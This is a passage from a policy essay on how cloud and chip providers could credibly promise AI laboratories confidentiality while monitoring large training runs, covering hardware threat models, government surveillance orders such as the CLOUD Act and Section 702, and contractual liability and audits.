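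### Should the detector be public?

Customers can check an attested monitor by reading its code, but evaders can study it too, as they did in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests.

O'Gara and colleagues lean towards publishing how the monitoring mechanism works, because developers are more likely to accept a mechanism they understand. They also cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s American design that let government agencies listen to encrypted calls and was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns. But they recognise that chip designers worry about theft and circumvention, and suggest publishing nothing else about the chip.

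Petrie and Aarne also want an open system, though they accept that keeping the classifier secret would make evasion riskier. They doubt that it would stay secret from a determined state, and some agreements would require openness anyway. They suggest updating the classifier periodically and running the new version on old records, so that an evader has to worry about future versions as well as the current one. The provider would then have to keep records that customers would prefer it to delete at once.

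Baker and colleagues consider how a developer could safely allow secret tests of its model. An approved program could let the tests run the model without reading its weights, and release only "pass" or "fail". One verdict a day over a 117-day run would reveal at most 117 bits, while a model with 300 billion two-byte weights contains 4.8 trillion. The limit would make it impossible to steal the model this way, but a secret test could still reveal a valuable fact, such as whether a laboratory was using a particular training method.

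Secrecy is easier to justify for a classifier than for a meter. If the hardware protects a FLOP counter from tampering, knowing how it counts doesn't change the total. But a classifier looks for patterns that usually accompany training, and an evader who knows them can try to avoid them. Schnabl and colleagues let auditors share their tests with regulators while everyone else sees only a hash. If a provider treated its classifier the same way, a laboratory could use attestation to confirm that the approved version was running, but would have to trust the regulator about what that version did.

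## Where hardware guarantees stop

Encrypted virtual machines and attested monitors both depend on chips that withstand tampering, but chip makers promise this only against the attackers listed in a product's threat model. An attack outside that list may still work, but the maker doesn't consider it a fault in the product or promise to fix it.

### What the chip makers exclude

The cloud provider is one of the main attackers these products are supposed to stop. In the paper introducing SEV-SNP, the protection on its server processors, AMD (2020) explains that customers may want to secure their work "from the cloud administrator". AMD therefore assumes that the hypervisor is malicious and may be conspiring with other software on the server. For the two earlier versions of the protection, AMD had assumed only that the hypervisor might contain mistakes. An AMD presentation has a slide titled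 "Threat Model – Untrusted Cloud Provider".

But the 2020 paper excludes attacks on the memory of a running server because they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". In its white paper on TDX, Intel offers protection against "limited forms of attacks that use physical access". *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope.

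| Attack | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor reads the customer's memory | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Somebody with physical access reads or alters data | Mostly excluded while the machine is running | Covered in "limited forms" | Basic attacks covered, sophisticated ones excluded |
| Provider refuses to run the job | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

A laboratory that rents a protected GPU depends on the threat models of both Nvidia and the maker of the server's processor. Nvidia aims to stop basic physical eavesdropping on the connections inside a server, but Nertney writes that the processor's maker has to protect the data in the server's main memory. The laboratory's data there is protected only against the attacks that AMD or Intel defends against.

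The attacker whom the chip makers exclude may be the compute provider, the company that the customer distrusts. AMD's reason for the exclusion makes sense for a burglar, who would struggle to get into a data centre and work on a server undisturbed, but a provider owns the building, employs the technicians and can take a server out of service without explaining why.

How much this matters depends on the customer. A hospital that rents from Google mostly has to worry about hackers and dishonest administrators. Both work remotely, and the threat models cover them. Google's guards also protect the hospital's data from burglars. Anthropic also rents from Google, but it has more reason to worry because the two companies compete.

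A customer could easily miss the exclusion. On a product page last reviewed in June 2026, Intel presents having to trust cloud operators as part of the problem that TDX solves and doesn't mention physical attacks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* opens by saying, without qualification, that TDX protects virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks". NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the cloud provider as untrusted but does not list physical access among the remaining risks. Kodalapura, a security researcher at Intel, is more careful and lists "simple physical attack protection" among TDX's objectives.

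### How AMD and Intel responded

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat these protections on current server processors. On 30 September, AMD responded to one such report in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), saying that it planned no fix because the attack fell outside its threat model. Four weeks later, AMD responded the same way to another report, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

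Intel responded to the second report the same day in *TEE.fail* (2025), saying the finding "does not change" its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel had described previous findings as specific to its third generation of Xeon server processors. The new finding also applied to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, so customers could not avoid the problem by renting newer machines.

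Both companies have a reasonable defence. A chip can't control who has physical access to it, and AMD had published its exclusion more than five years earlier. Most customers also benefit from a product that stops remote attacks, even if it can't stop the owner of the building. But a laboratory that distrusts its provider still has to find physical protection elsewhere.

AMD has since fixed one physical attack that it considers out of scope. Its August advisory, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the chip's security processor, which AMD's threat model treats as fully trusted. AMD released the updates as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection beyond what it had promised, so customers can't count on such fixes.

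Both companies do fix flaws that let a provider's software break the protection. In April 2026, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) reported that a missing check could have let a server's administrator interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD had already released firmware updates for its main server processors. It also published the values that customers can check in an attestation report to confirm that a server has the fix.

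In 2025, Google examined TDX with Intel's help and found a more serious flaw, which let the hypervisor take full control of a protected virtual machine. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes this flaw and four others that could leak confidential memory from the Intel software that manages these machines. All five were in the version Intel was shipping at the time, and Intel says it has fixed them.

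Before the worst flaw was fixed, a provider that knew about it might have been able to break the protection remotely. Swidowski and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against Google's customers. Google looked for these flaws and published them, which counts in its favour. However, Google runs the hypervisor that TDX is supposed to keep out, so a rival laboratory has to trust Google's account of what happened on Google's own servers.

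### Trusting the chip maker

Confidential computing moves much of the customer's trust from the provider to the chip maker. Intel supplies every trusted part of TDX outside the customer's virtual machine, including the program that signs attestation reports. Nvidia writes and signs all the firmware on its GPUs, and the chain of signatures on a GPU's attestation report ends at a certificate that Nvidia controls.

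Nvidia says it destroys all other copies of the private key it fuses into each H100, but customers can't verify this. Anyone who kept a copy could make another device pass as that GPU, and a customer might then send its weights to an unprotected machine.

Nvidia's design is also hard for outsiders to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) calls the published information "fragmented and incomplete" and says only one component of the system is open source. Intel is more open with TDX, and Google had the source code for its main software module. But Swidowski and colleagues could not review MCHECK, a component that verifies the server's configuration, because its source code was unavailable. They describe MCHECK as "undocumented, closed source, and complex".

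Chip makers have less to gain from reading a customer's data than a provider with competing models does. Nvidia develops its own models, called Nemotron, but it earns most of its income from selling chips and could lose many customers if anyone discovered a backdoor in them.

Outside reviews make hidden faults easier to find, and Intel has worked with Google and Microsoft on joint reviews. Intel's own researchers also found 76 vulnerabilities over five internal exercises, according to Kodalapura. These reviews give customers evidence that experts have looked for faults, but they can't show that none remain. The TDX software module also grew by 34,862 lines of code between versions 1.0 and 1.5, according to Swidowski and colleagues.

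Another answer is to rely on several manufacturers, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres, so that no single manufacturer can forge all the evidence. This protects less against a provider with physical access, because the provider has every manufacturer's chips in its building, and AMD and Intel exclude similar physical attacks from their threat models.

### Trusting the updates

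A chip maker can also change the protection after the customer has started using it. The maker writes and signs firmware updates, and the provider installs them. These updates can deliver fixes, but they could also deliver a back door that the maker added by choice or under a government's orders.

The processor should reject any update that its maker has not signed, but this check can fail. SecurityWeek reports that a flaw in this check on AMD processors could have let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. That could have exposed or altered the data in a protected virtual machine. AMD released a fix, and customers can confirm through attestation that a server has it.

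Intel gives each trusted component a security version number and includes these numbers in attestation reports. After an important fix, the server gets a new key for signing its reports, so a customer can refuse to send data to servers that have not installed the update. But the customer can't tell from a higher version number whether the new code contains a back door, and still relies on the chip maker, or on outsiders who have reviewed the code.

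Customers also learn about updates late. AMD released server fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025 for a flaw it disclosed in April 2026. For about four months, customers who relied only on the public advisory would not have known to demand the new version. A provider that received the update in December could have used that time to study what had changed.

Long training runs make this harder. AMD's fix for the microcode flaw required a restart. A laboratory might learn of a similar flaw on day 40 of a 117-day run. It could restart thousands of servers and lose some time resuming from a saved copy of the model, or it could continue on machines with a published weakness.

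### Signals that escape encryption

Even when encryption works, a program can reveal secrets through side channels, such as how long it takes, which parts of memory it uses or how much power it draws. Chip makers mostly leave customers' programmers to deal with side channels.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from how protected virtual machines use memory. Intel says that customers can prevent this by following its programming guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* describes the techniques as already known and outside AMD's threat model. Both companies want programmers to avoid code whose use of memory depends on secret values.

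This advice is practical for a small program that handles passwords, but a laboratory's training software is much larger and changes often. Neural networks have some natural protection because multiplying two tables of numbers usually accesses memory in the same order regardless of their values. That order can still reveal the size of the tables, and therefore something about the model's design. Models that use only some of their weights for each token could reveal more, because the choice of weights depends on the data.

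Newer hardware closes some of these channels. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) says Zen 5 processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor and restrict what the hypervisor can learn from performance counters, which record a processor's internal activity. When researchers showed that power readings could expose secret keys, AMD (2026) pointed to a setting that stops the hypervisor from reading the processor's own power measurements.

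Stronger hardware protections could make training harder to detect. AMD's 2020 paper describes "fingerprinting" as trying to work out what code a virtual machine is running from its memory use and performance counters. A training monitor does much the same thing. AMD offered no protection against fingerprinting at the time, partly because it considered customers' data more sensitive than their code, but said that later versions might. That protection would help laboratories keep their training code secret, but a provider that had promised to monitor training would lose some of its evidence.

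### Reading as a deliberate act

An employee who controls the hypervisor can remotely read the memory of a customer's ordinary virtual machine, and the employer may never find out. On an up-to-date protected machine, the employee would need to know of an unfixed flaw or have physical access to the server. A hacker who broke into the provider's systems would need the same.

A provider that wanted a rival's weights could still order its technicians to extract them. But it would need people to extract the weights, people to use them and managers to approve both, and any of them could later testify. It would also struggle to convince a court that the access was a mistake. These risks are a considerable deterrent for a provider with a large cloud business.

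The argument against relying on this protection is that a rival might need to steal the weights only once. The 600 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would fit on a single server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The managers who would approve the theft would also benefit most from it. Attestation does not show the customer who has had access to the machine.

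Hardware protection makes the confidentiality promise much harder, but not impossible, to break, and a physical attack might go unnoticed.

Physical security could fill this gap if someone other than the provider controlled it. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should be tamper-evident instead of perfectly tamper-proof, and compares this approach to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civil nuclear sites. Seals and cameras can show that an owner has opened a server, though they can't stop a determined owner from doing so.

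Evidence of tampering would be more useful to a government than to a laboratory. AMD said in a September 2025 advisory that physical access could compromise a protected machine's integrity as well as its confidentiality, so a provider might be able to interfere with an attested monitor to protect its largest customer. If inspectors found a broken seal, they could stop relying on that server's reports and investigate the run. A laboratory that found one might already have lost its weights, which an inspection could not recover.

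Outside custody goes further by keeping the provider's staff away from the machines. The partner firms from which Anthropic plans to lease sites could control who enters, and they would have less use for stolen weights if they built no models of their own. Anthropic would still have to trust them not to let anyone else in. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that both sides help secure, which avoids relying on one custodian, but it would be much smaller than a training cluster.

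Repairs would be the main practical problem at full scale, because a broken seal is weak evidence of tampering if technicians routinely open servers. The 117-day run on 25,000 chips would fill 3,125 eight-chip servers. If each server needed one repair a year, technicians would open about 1,000 of them during the run, or eight or nine a day. The laboratory could send its own staff to watch each repair if its contract gave them access to the building.

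## When a government can order the promise broken

A government can order a provider to hand over a laboratory's data, even if the laboratory's own staff watch every repair. The provider may have posted a bond and may stand to lose a large business if it breaks confidentiality, but neither gives it a legal right to refuse. Standard cloud contracts such as AWS's exempt such orders from their confidentiality terms.

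A government that receives reports about training runs also promises, at least implicitly, to use the monitoring only to find dangerous runs. Customers would have to believe the government as well as the provider.

### Why a ruler's promise needs restraints

Schelling's house buyer could bind himself because a court would enforce his bet, but a sovereign ruler has no court above him. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines how England dealt with this problem in the seventeenth century. The Stuart kings forced their subjects to lend them money, often repaid it late and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments to the bankers who had lent to him.

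After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and had shown it could replace a king, and judges later gained protection from dismissal. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that the government could borrow more because it could no longer default at will. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) dispute the timing because they found that rates stayed high for decades after the revolution. Lenders may have wanted to see the new institutions survive a few crises before accepting lower rates.

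A laboratory is in much the same position as those lenders. It can't punish a government that misuses training records, so it has to ask whether a court or a legislature could.

### What American law can demand

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what cloud companies may tell American officials. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network, which seems to include those that rent out AI chips. A provider generally may not volunteer a customer's records to a federal or state body unless the customer consents or the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that customers can sue over improper disclosures.

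The ban on volunteering usage records complicates a purely voluntary monitoring promise. A provider that told the Commerce Department about a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP without the customer's consent might be breaking the law, since a large run is not in itself an emergency. Congress could authorise the reports, or customers could agree to them in their contracts. The ban does not seem to cover disclosure to foreign governments.

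Officials who want more can compel it, and the legal test gets stricter as the information gets more sensitive.

| Power | What it reaches | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Customer's name, payment details, length and type of service | Often no judge |
| Court order | Other records, such as network logs | A judge, on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation |
| Search warrant | Customer content | A judge, on probable cause |
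| Section 702 directive | Communications of foreign targets abroad | A court approves the yearly programme but not each target |

A court can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about a demand.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that these powers extend to data stored abroad, requiring providers under US jurisdiction to produce whatever they possess or control. It ended a dispute that had reached the Supreme Court, in which Microsoft fought a 2013 warrant for emails it kept in Dublin. Under the Act, an American warrant can reach the data of a laboratory that rents Microsoft's chips in Malaysia. The provider can ask a judge to set a warrant aside if obeying it would break another country's law, but the Act's own procedure for this covers only some customers and some countries.

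### Section 702 and data centres

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, serves intelligence agencies rather than criminal investigators. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to a special court. If the court approves them, the government can direct providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

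The government is not allowed to target Americans or anyone inside the United States, so it could not target OpenAI. It could target a French or Japanese laboratory that rented chips from an American provider if the agencies expected to get foreign intelligence by doing so. It is less clear whether a model's weights would count as a communication.

The original law applied to companies that offered the public computer storage or processing, so it probably covered most compute providers. But in 2022 the court ruled that one unnamed company's service fell outside the definition, as the law firm ZwillGen (2023) explains. The New York Times identified the company as a data centre for cloud computing, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance.

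Congress widened the definition in April 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) says it now includes any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to carry or store communications. The law exempts homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodation such as hotels, but not data centres. Its wording therefore covers data centres, although the government has never publicly confirmed that they were the reason for the change.

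For AI laboratories, the wider definition matters most where one company runs the building and another runs the cloud service. The firms due to manage sites for Anthropic might not have counted as communications providers under the old wording, but they probably would under the new one because they have physical access to the servers.

The Brennan Center says officials drafted the change more broadly than necessary so that nobody could work out which kind of company had won in court. To reassure critics, Garland (2024), then the attorney general, endorsed a letter in which the Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of service in the court case. The department also promised to report to Congress every six months on how it was using the definition. Warner (2024) recorded in *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* that the Senate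 Intelligence Committee understood the law the same way and would work to write the limit into a later bill.

That limit never became law, and the Trump administration has not repeated the promise, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). No evidence has emerged that the government has used the wider power against other companies. But the promise had the weakness that North and Weingast describe, because it depended on the people who made it staying in office.

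Section 702 has since expired. Congress extended the April 2026 deadline by 10 days and then by 45 (The Washington Times, 2026), and the automatic repeal took effect on 12 June. But existing orders remain in force, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they allow collection until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service notes that a provider that ignores an existing directive can still be in contempt of court.

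Supporters want to revive the law through the annual defence bill, but by 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include it. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits for the new Congress (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). If nothing passes, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the current approval runs out.

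### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. It asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft examines each request and resists those without a legal basis.

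Carniaux could hardly have given the guarantee, because Microsoft is headquartered in the United States and the CLOUD Act applies even to data it stores in France. If he had, the senators would have had good reason to disbelieve it.

Microsoft can credibly promise only to contest weak requests, tell customers about them where the law allows, and publish how many it receives. It has some incentive to keep that promise, because European governments are large customers and could switch providers. But its assurance about the past is hard for outsiders to check, since secrecy orders can prevent a company from disclosing a particular request.

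### Apple's encrypted backups

The French senators asked about data that Microsoft holds and could hand over. Britain made a different request of Apple, which had given up the ability to read some customers' data.

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that encrypts most of what a customer stores in iCloud, including backups, with keys kept on the customer's devices. Apple never has the keys, so it can't decrypt that data in response to a warrant. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly reports that a court document, based on "assumed facts", describes the order as covering all customers' iCloud data, not only what the optional setting protects.

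Apple withdrew the setting in Britain the following month instead of building a way around it, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2025). Apple then took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. The government wanted even the existence of the claim kept secret, but the tribunal refused and named the parties in April 2025.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September, reportedly limited to British users. Apple's first claim ended that month because circumstances had changed, and the company filed a second in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

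On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" and rejected the argument that admitting this would damage national security (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Customers outside Britain could still turn the setting on as of 21 November (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

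A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it had used to help the police for years. This is partly right, because Apple could read ordinary iCloud backups long before it offered the new setting. But for customers who had turned the setting on, Apple would have had to build a means of access that didn't exist.

The secrecy of such an order matters as much as the order itself. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that people who receive these notices are not allowed to disclose them. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general and the vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. A compute provider under the same kind of order might be unable to warn the laboratory whose weights were at risk.

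### Handing over data and building access

Trusted execution environments work well against an order to hand over what the provider holds. Suppose prosecutors obtain a warrant for everything a provider has on the 117-day training run, which took place on confidential machines. The provider can comply fully by supplying invoices, power readings, network records and encrypted files, but it can't supply the weights because it has no key. The messaging service Signal responded similarly to a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, when it could provide only the time someone created an account and the date the account last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

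The protection fails if the laboratory stores its keys with the provider or uses a managed service that handles readable data. A government can also serve its order on the laboratory directly, which would not break the provider's promise. The laboratory would then know about the demand and could contest it.

Countries differ on whether a government can order a company to build a new ability to read customer data. British law comes closest to clearly allowing it. The government can issue a notice requiring a company to remove protection applied by the company or on its behalf, if removal is practicable and an independent judicial commissioner approves. It is arguable whether this covers encryption inside an Intel or Nvidia chip. Australia's government has a similar power, but the law forbids it from requiring a company to create a systemic weakness.

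American law is unsettled on whether courts can make a company help break its own security. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone, relying on the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way in. A judge in New York rejected a similar request the same year, and no appeals court has resolved the question. Under the CLOUD Act, data-sharing agreements with other countries may not require providers to be able to decrypt data, but the act doesn't settle what American courts can order.

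A government might get around a TEE by making the provider stop offering confidential machines, much as Apple stopped offering its encrypted backups in Britain. Attestation gives the laboratory some protection, because the laboratory's software can refuse to release the weights to a machine that fails attestation. The laboratory would notice that the machines were no longer confidential even if a secrecy order silenced the provider.

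Attestation would not detect a back door in firmware that the chip maker had signed, or a physical attack that left the attestation report unchanged. A government with a national intelligence agency is better equipped to carry out such an attack than most cloud companies. A section 702 directive can also require a provider to supply facilities and assistance, though no public ruling settles whether this includes weakening encryption. TEEs therefore protect a laboratory well against an ordinary warrant, but much less reliably against a state willing to order covert access.

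### A monitor with a second use

Even a monitor that examines very little may worry customers if a government could later order the provider to use it to look for something else. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced a plan to scan photos on customers' phones for images of child sexual abuse before upload to iCloud.

The phone would have calculated a hash of each photo, designed to stay the same after changes such as resizing, and compared it with hashes of known abuse images. Apple would have learned nothing until an account had about 30 matches. To enforce this limit, the design would have given Apple one piece of a decryption key with each match.

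The method is easiest to see with a limit of two. The phone picks a secret straight line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each match reveals one point on the line. The point (1, 10) alone fits a line with any crossing, so it tells Apple nothing about the key. A second point, (2, 13), leaves only one possibility:

$$y = 7 + 3x$$

The key is 7. For a limit of 30, a curve of degree 29 replaces the line.

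Apple's scanning plan was a careful attempt to detect one thing and learn nothing else, which is also the aim of a good training monitor. Critics objected that the same method could detect political cartoons if someone put them on the list. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and would use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. But customers couldn't read the list, and a binding order might have overridden Apple's refusal. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* recalls that Apple postponed the plan within weeks and shelved it in 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Apple argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

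Because Apple never launched the system, the case can't show that a government would have misused it. Section 702 is better evidence that the purposes of a surveillance programme expand. Congress authorised it to collect foreigners' communications, but the FBI and other agencies also search those communications for information about Americans. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told the Senate that in 2021 the FBI made up to 3.4 million such searches of data systems that included section 702 material. She calls this a "bait and switch". In 2024 Congress also added drug trafficking to the intelligence that agencies can collect. Supporters can reply that Congress debated these uses and that drug trafficking is a serious threat, but a company that agreed to help in 2008 agreed to a narrower programme.

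What else a compute monitor could be used for depends on how it works. A FLOP counter has few other uses, although trade officials could use its records to gauge a foreign laboratory's progress. A classifier that accepts software updates could be changed to recognise other kinds of work, such as scientific simulation. A monitor that read customers' computer memory could search for almost anything, including journalists' names or a competitor's source code.

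### Limiting what the government can do

Congress could pass a monitoring law that listed the records providers must keep, set a FLOP threshold and banned all other uses. Agencies drafted the 2024 definition broadly to hide which company they were targeting, but a threshold for training runs can be public from the start. A later Congress could still widen the law, but only by a public vote, which would give customers more warning than a new interpretation of a vague statute.

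Courts have restrained governments in several of these disputes. The American surveillance court ruled for the unnamed company in 2022, and the British tribunal twice rejected the government's case for secrecy. But Congress changed the American law within two years of the 2022 ruling, and Apple's customers in Britain have lacked the encrypted setting since February 2025 while the litigation continues. A judgment that takes two years offers limited protection to a laboratory whose training methods may be out of date within a year.

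Published counts can reveal a change in how the government uses its powers. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to CyberScoop. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, says the 2024 reforms had a dramatic effect. Goitein doubts the 2024 figure because FBI agents had also used a filter that found Americans' communications without counting as a search. An outside body would need to decide what counts. Publishing counts for training runs could also expose customers, because there are so few large ones that a laboratory could infer what its main rival was doing from even a yearly total.

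A customer that distrusts one government can rent from an operator under another's jurisdiction. France encourages this through SecNumCloud, a security certification that limits foreign ownership and requires protection from non-European law. The French companies Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to run Microsoft's cloud software, and Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's. Microsoft and Google supply the technology but don't control the operators, so an American warrant served on either company should not reach the operators' data.

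The French operator still has to obey French orders, and it depends on American companies for software updates and AI chips. A French hospital may accept that. A laboratory might also prefer the French operator if France had less interest in its weights than the United States did. But an operator beyond the reach of American warrants would probably also be beyond the reach of an American monitoring law. The US government would then have to obtain reports through conditions on its chip exports or an agreement with France, and French law could forbid the operator to send them.

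## Penalties, auditors and reputation

A provider might read a laboratory's data for profit, even without a government order. If the laboratory can't rely entirely on hardware to prevent this, it has to consider what the provider would lose by doing it. The provider might owe damages, fail an audit or lose future business.

### What a breach would cost under the contract

A hostage (something the promiser forfeits by cheating) is a deterrent only if it is worth more than the promiser would gain by cheating. In a cloud contract, the closest thing to a hostage is the provider's liability for damages, which providers' standard terms keep small. AWS limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the services involved during the previous 12 months. It also excludes liability for lost profits and "the value of your content".

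Suppose a start-up pays AWS $20 million a year and has spent $300 million developing a model. If AWS copied the weights, the start-up could claim at most $20 million under these terms, and it would have to show losses that they don't exclude, perhaps the cost of investigating the breach. A laboratory that pays AWS billions a year would have a much higher limit, but the same exclusions would apply unless it had negotiated them away.

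Google (2025) sets the same 12-month limit in its cloud terms but removes it for fraud and for infringing the customer's intellectual property, which it defines to include trade secrets. A laboratory could therefore claim far more if Google stole its training methods than if Google carelessly let somebody else see them. Google lists no changes to these clauses among its updates between February and June 2026.

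| | Usual limit | Losses excluded | Main exceptions for a customer whose secrets the provider took |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 12 months' fees | Lost profits, value of the customer's content | Liability that the law doesn't let AWS limit |
| Google Cloud | 12 months' fees | Lost profits, indirect losses | Fraud, infringement of intellectual property |
| Microsoft (2019 terms) | 12 months' fees | Lost profits, loss of business information | Violation of intellectual property rights |

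Customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit on the provider's liability. In two enterprise agreements collected by Law Insider, a database of contract clauses, Microsoft accepted a limit of 24 times the monthly payment, twice the usual amount. But providers can be especially cautious about accepting liability for customer data. Microsoft's older *Online Services Supplemental Terms and Conditions* dealt separately with breaches of confidentiality but limited the company's liability for customer data "in all cases" to what the customer had paid.

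American law adds penalties to those in the contract. Stealing trade secrets is a crime for which a court can fine a company up to three times the secret's value, and the victim can also sue for damages. A provider that deliberately took a rival's weights would risk far more than a year's fees if someone could prove the theft.

A penalty requires a breach of contract, and some contracts allow the provider to read customers' content. Google reserves the right to review customer data when it investigates a possible violation of its acceptable use policy. If Google read a laboratory's files during such an investigation, the laboratory might have no claim.

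The specialist provider CoreWeave has agreed to stricter terms with some customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Aggregate Statistics Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three CoreWeave contracts. The clause lets CoreWeave collect operating statistics, such as error rates and capacity utilisation, only if they relate to its own performance. The statistics must not be detailed enough to reveal the customer's data or confidential information. Another clause, in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, gives CoreWeave "no obligation (or right)" to examine customer data for information subject to specific legal requirements.

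These clauses make a breach easier to identify, but they would also restrict monitoring. CoreWeave could record how busy its machines were to check that it was delivering the service, but using the same readings to detect undeclared training might break the contract. CoreWeave could ask each customer to agree to an exception. A customer hiding a training run would presumably refuse, so a law requiring the monitoring would be more reliable.

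### AWS puts Nitro in its terms

AWS has turned one of its technical claims into a contract term. In Section 96 of its Service Terms, AWS promises that "there are no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read or copy customers' content on servers that use the Nitro System, which is designed to keep AWS staff out. APIs here are the fixed commands that staff use to operate the machines. AWS said it added these controls to the terms for every customer because they were so fundamental to Nitro, according to Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*.

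The Nitro clause makes a breach easier to prove than AWS's general promise does. A customer would only have to show that staff had a way to look at its content, not that AWS had actually looked for a reason the contract didn't allow. This follows Schelling's advice to write agreements about things both sides can observe, although a customer would still need a whistle-blower or an inspector to find out what staff could do.

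The clause adds little to what AWS would have to pay, because the same limit and exclusions apply. AWS could remove the clause at any time, but customers and journalists would notice and ask why. The clause therefore probably matters more as a public statement that AWS would be embarrassed to withdraw than as a way to get compensation.

### What an outside auditor checks

Customers usually can't inspect a provider's machines themselves. Customers of AWS's main computing service waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers. An AI lab on these standard terms couldn't send staff to watch technicians repair the machines that hold its model weights.

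AWS is stricter about servers it installs at a customer's site under its Outposts service. It forbids the customer to open them, warns that they may contain tamper monitoring, and withdraws any security commitments that depend on AWS controlling the building. AWS evidently agrees that whoever controls the building could interfere with the machines.

Customers of the ordinary cloud have to rely on reports from outside auditors. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC Group's report, Redford and Kuan (2023) examined seven of AWS's claims about staff access and concluded that the design fully supported all of them.

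The review explains how AWS tries to stop a dishonest employee. To operate a server, an employee needs a digital token that expires quickly and works only for specified machines. Quotas limit how many machines the employee can affect, and software monitors the logs for unusual activity. The design also forbids emergency procedures that bypass security. It forbids software versions made for a single machine as well, which matters to a laboratory that fears AWS might install a special version only on the laboratory's servers.

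But Redford and Kuan reviewed only the design of Nitro. They interviewed AWS engineers, watched shared screens and read internal documents that stayed on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing, and their assignment excluded the hypervisor, the firmware and the physical security of the buildings. They say they can't confirm that AWS built the system as designed. They also offer no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chooses to make them or somebody forces it to.

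The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep out individual employees, but weaker evidence that Amazon couldn't decide, as a company, to read a competitor's data. Redford and Kuan argue that AWS and its staff have no business reason to want access to customer content. That is probably true of most customers, but not of laboratories whose models compete with Amazon's.

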